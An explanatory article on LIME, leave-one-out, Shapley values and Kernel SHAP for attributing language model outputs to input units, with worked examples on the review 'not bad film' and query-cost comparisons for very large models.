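# LIME and related feature attribution methods, and what they cost on very large language models

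## Language models, tokens and explanations of a single output

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They split the input into pieces and score each piece by how far it raised or lowered the output. If a model classes a film review as positive, the pieces might be the review's words, with a high score for "superb" and a negative one for "overlong". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the most widely used of these methods. LIME runs the model on many copies of the input with parts missing, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores.

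Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on text and image classifiers, which output a label with a probability. Large language models are far bigger and output text instead. Applying LIME to them requires some care in defining the "input pieces" and the "output".

### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives typical vocabulary sizes of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At that size, most English words have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. The splits can look arbitrary. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence but as two at the start, where it is capitalized. Text in other languages tends to be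 split into more tokens than its English equivalent, because English dominates the text from which tokenizers learn their vocabularies. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a sentence from a plantain recipe takes 18 tokens in English and 33 in Spanish, where "hondo" (deep) is split into "h" and "ondo".

Few readers want to know how much a word fragment like "ondo" contributed to an answer, so whoever sets up an explanation can choose to score larger pieces of the input, such as words, sentences or paragraphs. A scored piece of any size is called a unit. Smaller units give a finer explanation but require more scores.

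A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The network first produces a real number for each candidate, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A forward pass is one such computation through the whole network, from input tokens to output probabilities. To write text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again for the next one.

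The parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine the output of a forward pass. Training sets them, and then they stay fixed, whatever a user types. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is now the largest open model (one whose parameters anyone may download) by that measure, as People's Daily reported in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

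In many large models, though, the total parameter count overstates the computation in a forward pass. These models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a gating function sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review of such systems, calls this the main way that production systems separate a model's capacity from the computation needed to run it. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them, or about 3 percent, for each token.

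An explanation needs a single number to explain, called the target score here. For a classification task, this number is easy to find. Jurafsky and Martin give the model a prompt ending "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Either probability, or its logit, can be the target score.

A written answer of several hundred tokens has no such obvious number. The standard solution is to keep the answer the model gave and ask how probable exactly that answer is. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response R with tokens r₁ to rₘ, given an input x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Products of hundreds of numbers below one become tiny, so in practice people take logarithms, and the product turns into a sum:

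log P(R | x) = log P(r₁ | x) + log P(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log P(rₘ | x, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable response. Scoring a response takes much less computation than generating one. Because the tokens are already known, one forward pass over the input and response together gives every term of the sum, whereas generation needs another pass for each new token.

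### One score per unit

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a list of d units and returns d real numbers, one attribution score for each unit. The definition doesn't specify how to compute the scores, and methods differ a good deal in how they do it.

Feature attribution is a narrow kind of explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish it from explanation in general, which also includes similar past cases and accounts of what would have changed the outcome. They also distinguish it from interpretability, which they treat as a property of the model itself, namely how far a person can predict or audit the model's behaviour from its structure.

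*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and therefore six units. Replacing "never" with a placeholder gives a masked input, "Her acting ___ fails to impress", and running the model on it is one query. The sentiment score flips from positive to negative, so "never" matters. But it matters only in combination with "fails", and a list with one number per word cannot record that. Kang and colleagues report that the usual methods give both words a positive score, which looks odd if each word is read on its own.

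A high score also does not mean that the unit supports the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a model that misreads a sentence in a source document and then states something false. A search for supporting evidence would find nothing in the document, but an attribution method should give the misread sentence a high score because it led the model to make the statement.

### Post-hoc, local and model-agnostic

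LIME has all three of these properties, and discussions of it often treat them as one. The properties are independent, and how much compute a method needs depends mostly on the last.

A post-hoc method explains a finished model without retraining or redesigning it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, describes systems in which one component extracts a snippet of the input and a second component predicts from only that snippet. The snippet explains one output, as LIME's scores do, but the technique can't be applied to an existing model that was built differently.

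A local explanation is about one output for one input, while a global one describes how the model behaves in general. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that neither can replace the other for judging single features, because a word that matters across a whole dataset may not affect the output for a particular review. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey explanation methods for language models in *Towards Transparent AI*. They list LIME and ACDC, a method that looks for working parts inside a network, as post-hoc methods, with LIME local and ACDC global.

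A model-agnostic method needs only black-box access, which means the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing parameters, internal activations or gradients. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input number, and computing it requires access to the network itself. Gradient-based attribution is post-hoc and local, but it is not model-agnostic. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) notes that this rules it out for a commercial model behind an API, the interface through which customers' programs send text to the model.

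Some black-box services return token probabilities along with the text, and others return only the text. With text alone, there is no log-probability to use as a target score, so one has to compare the wording of whole responses. *RoPE-LIME* treats this as a serious source of noise, since a small change to the input can produce quite different text.

Access and size are separate obstacles, although the largest models often present both. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and compute its gradients if they have the hardware to hold its 2.8 trillion parameters. A small model behind a restrictive API is cheap to query, but its users can't inspect its internals.

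### Fidelity, the deletion test and plausibility

Two checks are standard for judging the quality of a set of scores, and both compare the scores with what the model does on masked inputs.

Fidelity applies to methods such as LIME that fit a surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates the large one on masked versions of a single input. It measures how well the surrogate predicts the large model's output on masked inputs that played no part in the fitting. The condition matters. A linear surrogate with as many weights as it had queries to learn from can usually reproduce those queries exactly and still be useless on the next one. Where the output is a decision, fidelity can simply be an accuracy: if surrogate and model agree on 90 of 100 unseen masked inputs, it is 0.9. Where the output is a number, the usual measure is R². Write f(z) for the target score on masked input z, g(z) for the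 surrogate's prediction, and f̄ for the average of the target scores. Then, summing over the unseen masked inputs,

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

Suppose the target scores on four unseen masked inputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the surrogate predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2, and the target scores' squared distances from their average add up to 20, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A surrogate that always predicted the average would get zero, and a worse one would get a negative value. The check requires additional queries. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 fresh masked inputs for each text, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. An everyday user of a large model would use far fewer.

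The deletion test needs no surrogate, only a ranking of the units. One removes the k units with the highest scores and measures how much the target score falls:

drop(k) = f(x) − f(x without its k highest-scoring units)

If the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for the full review and 0.35 after the top three words are removed, drop(3) is 0.55. DeYoung and colleagues use this measure for classifiers and call it comprehensiveness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-probability of the original response in place of the class probability. A larger drop means the method found units that mattered more. No particular drop counts as a pass, because some outputs depend on a few words and others on many, so the test is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same inputs.

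The two checks can give different results. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the ranking, so the deletion test gives the same result, but the surrogate's predictions become badly wrong.

Plausibility, as distinct from faithfulness, is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers often measure it by asking annotators to mark the words that justify a label and computing the overlap with the words that the method picked out. DeYoung and colleagues include such measures in their benchmark but state that agreement with annotators does not establish that the model relied on those words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need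 the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case, since the explanation gives the judge unearned confidence.

The literature does not use the word "faithfulness" consistently. Kang and colleagues use it for R², while Jacovi and Goldberg reserve it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A high R² does not by itself meet this stronger requirement, because a surrogate can predict a model's outputs on masked inputs without resembling the computation that produces them.

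### The objection from cost

The common view is that LIME and related methods are easy to read but need too much computation for the largest models. Palikhe and colleagues write that token-level explanations often become impractical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *RoPE-LIME* calls repeated queries to a closed model prohibitively expensive when the input is long. Butler and colleagues reach the same conclusion about an earlier method that needs about 20,000 queries for an input of 100 units, although that method looks for combinations of up to five units acting together, which is much harder than finding one score for each unit.

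The objection that these methods need too much compute on very large models holds only if a single query takes a lot of compute, an explanation needs a great many queries, and there is no way to get the same scores with less.

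## How LIME, Shapley values and leave-one-out score the words of an input

LIME, Shapley values and leave-one-out all use a set of masked inputs and the model's target score for each. They differ in which masked inputs they use and in how they combine the results into one score per unit. Each masked input requires a query, so the choice of masked inputs determines most of the compute. The arithmetic afterwards takes almost no compute, but it can change the result completely. The same eight queries can give the word "bad" a score of 0.4, zero or −0.4.

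### LIME step by step

LIME takes an input x, a number of queries N and a limit K on how many words the explanation may contain. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues give for text comes down to six steps:

1. List the d distinct words of the input and represent the input as a presence vector, a row of d ones.
2. Make N copies of the vector and change a random selection of ones to zeros in each.
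3. Delete the words marked zero to get N masked inputs, and query the model for the target score of each.
4. Give every masked input a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Use the weighted data to pick K words that predict the target score well.
6. Fit a linear model to those K words and report its weights as the attribution scores.

Only step 3 involves the model, so the running time depends mainly on N and how long a query takes. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, with N = 5,000. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a Google image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

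LIME's explanation refers only to whether each word is present, even if the text classifier represents each word internally as hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a person. Because the presence vector has one entry per distinct word, LIME deletes either every copy of a word or none. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) gives the example of a document that contains "good" ten times and loses all ten at once. Deleting every copy together is reasonable for a short review, but in a long prompt "not" may have a different effect in every sentence, and a single score can't separate those effects.

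Some model behaviour can't be described in terms of which parts of the input are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No single patch is responsible for the label, so scores for patches can't explain it. A text model that reacts to word order raises a similar problem, since deleting words leaves the rest in their original order.

In step 2, LIME's default code for text picks how many words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then deletes that many words at random. The masked inputs therefore range from nearly complete texts to empty ones. The default N is 5,000.

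The weight in step 4 comes from a function called the proximity kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a masked input, D(x, z) is its distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, D is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two presence vectors. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that this depends only on how many words are missing. If a fraction t of the words is missing, then D = 1 − √(1 − t). The default code uses a width equivalent to σ² = 0.125, which gives a text a weight of 0.98 when a tenth of its words are missing, 0.50 when half are missing, and 0.02 when nine tenths are missing. LIME is therefore local only in a fairly loose sense, since texts with half their words missing still substantially affect the result.

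The surrogate is a linear function of the presence vector, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, so each word that is present adds its weight to the prediction. LIME measures how badly g imitates the model by a weighted sum of squared errors over the masked inputs:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The full objective adds a term for complexity. LIME's explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

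where Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero word weights and infinite if it has more. Ribeiro and colleagues include the limit because they don't consider a linear model interpretable merely because it is linear. If hundreds or thousands of words contribute, a reader can look up any single weight and still have no idea why the model gave its output.

The limit makes the objective hard to minimise exactly, because any combination of K words could be the best one, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100. LIME approximates the solution with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A large enough penalty makes every weight zero, and as the penalty decreases, words enter the model one after another. LIME selects K words this way, then refits their weights by weighted least squares without the penalty, because Lasso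 also shrinks the weights of the words it selects.

A linear surrogate may fit poorly even close to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masked inputs and reporting it to the user. A proper test of fidelity needs masked inputs that weren't used to fit the surrogate, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations don't set any aside for testing.

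### Eight masked inputs, three sets of scores

A review of three words is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose a classifier reads "not bad film" and its probability of "positive" follows the formula

f = 0.5 − 0.1n − 0.4b + 0.8nb

where n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for "bad". The word "film" has no effect. Each of the other two words lowers the probability when it appears without its partner, "bad" much more than "not", but together they raise it. With three words there are eight possible inputs, counting the original and the empty text.

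| Input | Words removed | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| not bad film | 0 | 0.8 |
| not bad ___ | 1 | 0.8 |
| not ___ film | 1 | 0.4 |
| ___ bad film | 1 | 0.1 |
| not ___ ___ | 2 | 0.4 |
| ___ bad ___ | 2 | 0.1 |
| ___ ___ film | 2 | 0.5 |
| ___ ___ ___ | 3 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It uses only the first four rows and scores each word by how much the target score falls when that word alone goes missing:

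score of unit i = f(x) − f(x without unit i)

Removing "not" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Removing only "bad" lowers it to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.4, and "film" scores 0. Like "never" and "fails" in the earlier example, "not" and "bad" both get positive scores, because removing either word from this review lowers the classifier's probability that it is positive.

The three scores add up to 1.1, although the probability is only 0.8 and the whole review raises it by just 0.3 over the empty text. The excess arises because removing either "not" or "bad" destroys their joint effect, so each word gets credit for all of it. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use a simpler example to prove that leave-one-out scores need not add up to the total change in output. In their example, the output is 1 when two units are both present and 0 otherwise, so leave-one-out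 gives each unit a score of 1 and the scores add up to 2.

The method has long been used in language processing. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They were particularly interested in negative scores, which point to words that mislead the model. One of their networks did better on the strongly positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" after they erased "bonehead".

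Later versions differ in the target score and in how they treat the sign. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses the probability of the model's chosen class and counts a fall as positive. For written answers, *AttriBoT* (2024) uses the change in the log-probability of the response when one source text is removed from the prompt. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) uses the absolute change in the average log-probability per token. Dropping the sign makes sense for finding influential words, but the score then doesn't distinguish words that support the response from words that work against it.

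Shapley values use all eight rows. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here, the players are the words and the proceeds are the change in the target score. The method starts with the empty text, adds the words one at a time in some order, and records how much each word changes the target score. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

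Three words can be added in six orders. In half of them, "not" comes before "bad". Adding "not" then lowers the probability by 0.1, and adding "bad" later raises it by 0.4. In the other half, adding "bad" lowers the probability by 0.4, and adding "not" later raises it by 0.7. The average change is (−0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.3 for "not" and (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0 for "bad". Adding "film" never changes the probability, so it also gets 0.

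For d units, the same average has a formula that groups the orders by the set S of units that arrive before unit i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The factor in the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the units in which exactly the units in S come before i.

The Shapley values of the review add up to 0.3, the full change from the empty text to the complete one. They always add up to the full change, because the changes in any single order do. Sarpong and Commey list this property, known as efficiency, along with three others that a fair division should have. Units that contribute equally to every set should get equal scores, a unit that never changes anything should get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models should be the same weighted sum of the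 two models' scores. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all four properties.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted this result to explanations like LIME's, in which a surrogate adds up one number for each unit present. Among such explanations, only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions:

- *Local accuracy.* The surrogate matches the model exactly on the original input.
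- *Missingness.* A unit that is absent from the original input gets no credit.
- *Consistency.* If the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before whatever else is present, the unit's score does not fall.

The proof is sound, but it assumes the table is already filled in and doesn't specify what the model should see in place of a missing word. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice can matter, using a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1. If either number is replaced with 0 when missing, each gets a Shapley value of ½. If the first is replaced with 1 instead, and the second still with 0, the first never changes and the second gets all the credit. Similarly, in text, replacing "bad" with a placeholder would give different scores from replacing it with "good", and both sets would be valid Shapley values.

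A word can also have a Shapley value of zero even though it affects the model's output. In the example, "bad" and "film" both score 0. "Film" never changes the probability, but "bad" raises or lowers it by 0.4 in each of the six orders, and these changes cancel out. Leave-one-out would better show whether the classifier used the word "bad" at all.

The remaining method is to fit a linear surrogate, as LIME does. If all eight rows have the same weight, least squares gives 0.3 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0 for "film", with w₀ = 0.3. These match the Shapley values because at most two words interact in this example. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that an unweighted fit in general returns Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power. A Banzhaf value averages a word's effect over all sets of the other words, with equal weight on each set, whereas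 a Shapley value averages over the orders in which words can be added. If an output of 1 required three words together, each word would have a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

The fitted surrogate also approximates the classifier poorly. It predicts 0.6 when "not" is present and 0.3 when it is absent, which is off by 0.2 on all eight rows. Its R² on the rows it was fitted to is 0.36. Any linear surrogate for this classifier, whatever its weights, is off by at least 0.2 on at least one row.

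### How the width of the neighbourhood changes the scores

LIME gives more weight to masked inputs that are missing fewer words. Suppose the weight falls by a factor of four for each missing word, so that the complete review counts 64 times as much as the empty text. The fit now gives 0.54 for "not", 0.24 for "bad" and 0 for "film". The classifier and the eight target scores are the same as before, so the change in weighting alone has moved "bad" from irrelevant to clearly positive.

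*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives a rule that explains these numbers. If masked inputs are built by keeping each unit independently with probability p, and each is weighted by its probability of being built, the fitted score of a unit is its average effect when each other unit is present with probability p. A weight that falls by a factor of four per missing word corresponds to p = 0.8, since 0.8 is four times 0.2. "Not" raises the probability by 0.7 when "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.1 when "bad" is absent, so its score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.54. For "bad", the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.24.

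If the weight falls more steeply, p moves towards 1, the other words are almost always present, and the scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.7 and 0.4. Covert and colleagues show that leave-one-out is a special case of LIME's regression, in which the kernel ignores every masked input missing more than one unit and so makes the neighbourhood as narrow as possible.

At the opposite extreme, p approaches 0 and the regression uses only nearly empty texts. "Bad" then scores −0.4, its effect when it is the only word. A word's Shapley value is the average of its scores over all values of p from 0 to 1, as Marichal and Mathonet also show. It therefore gives equal weight to texts with almost nothing left and texts with almost nothing missing, so it is less local than its use for explaining single outputs might suggest.

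A narrow neighbourhood can hide the effect of words that duplicate each other. Suppose a review says "great, superb film", and the probability of "positive" is 0.9 if at least one of "great" and "superb" is present and 0.5 if neither is. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.4. In the Shapley calculation, whichever of the two words is added first gets 0.4 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.2 and together they account for the whole change.

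The table below shows the fitted scores in both examples as the neighbourhood narrows.

| Loss of weight per missing word | p | "not" | "bad" | "great" and "superb", each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Factor of 4 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Factor of 19 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Leave-one-out (the limit) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Redundancy is the more worrying problem in practice. A long prompt often states the important facts more than once, and leave-one-out can then score every one of those statements as unimportant. Covert and colleagues similarly warn that correlated features can all score near zero even when they are important as a group. Choosing larger units, so that the repeated statements fall into the same unit, may help, but it requires knowing about the repetition in advance.

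Leave-one-out can give a feature a score whose sign most people would consider wrong. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, a model gives a patient a sickness score of 5 for either fever or cough alone, 2 for both together, and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5, so leave-one-out gives each symptom −3, as if both counted against being sick. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1.

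When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this case and in one other, the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME's scores. This is evidence about plausibility, and the question favoured Shapley values because they are designed to divide credit. If the patient had asked how the score would change without the cough, the useful number would have been −3, which means that the score would go up by 3.

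Han and colleagues treat LIME, Kernel SHAP, leave-one-out and five other methods as linear approximations to the same model in different neighbourhoods, and prove that no choice of neighbourhood can be best everywhere. Call the smallest worst-case error that any linear surrogate can achieve over all inputs the minimum error. If a surrogate is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least as large as this minimum. For "not bad film", the minimum error is 0.2. The surrogate with the leave-one-out scores reproduces six of the eight rows exactly, but for the two rows that lack both "not" and "bad", it predicts a probability of −0.3 where the true value is 0.5, an error of 0.8.

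LIME's users still have to choose a width, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to do it. In one of their experiments, the score of the word "came" was negative at a narrow width and positive from somewhat below the default width upward. The score of "bad" in the example above also changes sign, as p passes 0.5.

LIME's method of sampling masked inputs is also part of the neighbourhood, and it can distort the scores on very short texts. With the default sampling and kernel that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, and no limit on the number of words, many samples of "not bad film" would give scores of about 0.37 for "not", 0.07 for "bad" and −0.14 for "film". The classifier ignores "film", but the word gets a negative score because the sampler always removes at least one word, so the only masked input that contains both "not" and "bad" is the one without "film". The classifier gives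 that input a high probability, and the regression attributes part of it to the absence of "film". In longer texts, many masked inputs contain both words along with most of the others, so the distortion is smaller.

### Kernel SHAP

Since LIME's scores depend on the kernel, Lundberg and Lee looked for a kernel that would make its regression return Shapley values. LIME's own choices do not, and Lundberg and Lee describe them as heuristic. Their solution, called Kernel SHAP, keeps the squared loss, drops the complexity penalty Ω and replaces the proximity kernel with

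π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of units present in z and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of d.

The formula divides by zero when k is 0 or d, so the empty text and the complete text get infinite weight. The surrogate must therefore match the target score exactly on both texts. This means that the intercept equals the target score of the empty text, and the intercept plus all the word scores equals the target score of the complete text. Implementations can impose these two conditions as constraints instead of computing with infinite weights.

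In "not bad film", the conditions fix the intercept at 0.5 and the sum of the three scores at 0.3. The other six rows all have k equal to 1 or 2, and for d = 3 the formula gives each of them a weight of 1/3. The regression then splits 0.3 among the three words to make the sum of squared errors on those six rows as small as possible. Giving all of it to "not" leaves errors of 0.4 on four rows and none on the other two, so the squared errors sum to 0.64. Giving 0.2 to "not" and 0.1 to "bad" raises the sum to 0.68, and every other split is also worse than giving it all to "not". The scores are therefore 0.3 for "not" and 0 for both "bad" and "film", the same as those from averaging over the six orders.

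The earlier fits aren't guaranteed to match the classifier on the complete text. With equal weights, the surrogate predicts 0.6 for the complete review, where the classifier gives 0.8. With weights that fall by a factor of four, it predicts about 0.77. LIME's scores, unlike Kernel SHAP's, therefore don't generally add up to a value that the user can check against the model's output.

With more units, Kernel SHAP's weights follow a very different pattern from LIME's. For ten units, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a masked input with one unit missing or only one unit left, and about 0.0014 to one with five units left. LIME's default kernel gives 0.98 to a text with one word missing and 0.02 to a text with one word left. Kernel SHAP thus weights almost empty texts as heavily as almost complete ones, which matches the definition of the Shapley value, in which a word is as likely to be added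 near the start as near the end.

Lundberg and Lee explain the link between the two calculations informally. A Shapley value is the difference between two averages, one over sets that contain the unit and one over sets that do not. An average is the number that minimises the sum of squared distances to a set of data points, so one might expect least squares with suitable weights to produce a Shapley value.

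The regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes all the masked inputs. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples N of them and returns an estimate. The older method samples separately for each unit. Regression uses queries more efficiently because each masked input helps estimate the values of all the units. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, one with ten features and one that used three of a hundred available features, Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer queries than separate sampling did. LIME's scores on these trees could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

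Kernel SHAP and LIME therefore need about the same amount of computation for a given N, so the choice between them depends on what the scores should mean. Kernel SHAP takes the difference between the model's output on the complete input and on an empty one, and divides it among the words. LIME describes how the output responds to deletions in a neighbourhood of the complete input, whose width the user sets. It also limits the explanation to K words, which makes it shorter.

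### How many queries each method needs

The number of queries depends on the number of units d, except where the user fixes it in advance.

| Method | Queries | d = 3 | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 4 | 21 | 101 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | 8 | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| LIME | N | N | N | N |
| Kernel SHAP | N | N | N | N |

Leave-one-out needs one query for the complete input and one for each unit, so it takes modest compute for a prompt with a dozen paragraphs but more as the input grows. According to *AttriBoT*, when there are many units, even leave-one-out can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the response.

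Computing exact Shapley values requires the target score of every possible combination of units, which means 2^d scores for d units. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 units. The 2^d figure assumes that the program stores and reuses each score. Naudot and colleagues calculate that a program that queries the model again for every comparison needs d × 2^d queries, or 10,240 instead of 1,024 for ten units.

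Storing results also helps when the model's responses are partly random. The scores add up to the total change only if the same masked input always has the same target score, and generating a new response each time can change that score, so terms that should cancel no longer do. But Naudot and colleagues caution that storing a single response for each combination can make the model look more predictable than it is.

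They also test a compromise between leave-one-out and exact Shapley values. A window of w neighbouring units slides along the input, and the program computes Shapley values for the units inside it while keeping everything outside unchanged. A window of one unit gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the input gives the exact Shapley values. For 20 units and a window of three, this takes at most 18 × 8 = 144 queries. However, the scores need not add up to the total change, and two units that play identical roles can get different scores because they have different neighbours. The method also fails to detect redundant statements that are too far apart to fit in the same window.

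Users of LIME and Kernel SHAP can choose N, but a smaller N gives noisier scores. In principle, LIME's objective also covers all 2^d masked inputs, as Covert and colleagues note, but LIME uses only N samples of them. Its default is 5,000 samples, whether the input is a twenty-word review or a two-thousand-word document. That is far more than the 21 queries leave-one-out needs for the review, but only about two and a half times as many as it needs for the document.

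## Applying LIME to generated text

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for classifiers, so applying it to a written response requires choosing which units to score, how to remove them, and how to turn the response into a target score. Once each masked input has a target score, fitting the surrogate works as it does for a classifier.

### Which units to score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences as units in ContextCite, their method for tracing a response back to documents in the prompt. This can still produce many units, since the Wikipedia articles in one of their question-answering datasets have 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

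When they scored single words, the surrogate was worse at predicting the effects of removing text. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words but only a few sentences. Words may also interact more strongly than sentences, as "not" and "bad" did in the review.

Some parts of a prompt don't need a score. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that doesn't score punctuation, formatting markers or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). When the model answers a question about a passage, MExGen leaves the question in place and scores only the passage.

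For software, the natural units are larger than words. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which computes Shapley values for prompts that ask a model to write or summarise code. If the input is code, a parser splits it into the function's declaration and its top-level statements. If the input is a written specification, another language model splits it into segments, such as individual requirements, and the program checks that the segments reproduce the original exactly. In their example, a prompt of 200 tokens becomes 8 units. That leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible masked inputs, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

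Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by inserting irrelevant sentences into prompts and keeping the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence between 1 and 5 percent of the total score on average, compared with 16 to 19 percent for random scores. This is a fairly easy test. Leave-one-out would give the sentence exactly zero, because removing it from the full prompt doesn't change the output in the selected cases. The test also can't establish that the prompt was divided into the right units, and Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that a model may rely on cues that cross the boundaries a programmer would draw.

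### Deleting or replacing text

ContextCite, MExGen and FeatureSHAP all delete the missing units. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, but it can change what the remaining sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. The target score then reflects both the missing information about Charlie and a new, false statement about John.

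A placeholder would at least mark the gap, but the placeholder itself may affect the model's output. A second model could instead fill the gap with words that fit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with BERT, an older language model trained to predict hidden words, and found no measurable benefit over deletion.

### Two kinds of target score

The more direct target score is the log-probability of the original response, which takes one forward pass per query to compute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, so that scores for long and short responses are on a similar scale.

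The method needs fuller access to probabilities than some services provide. For example, a service might return only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. Once an important sentence is removed from the input, the tokens of the original response may no longer be among them. The service also has to score text that the user supplies, not just text the model generates. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could get such scores for Granite-3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, but not reliably for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

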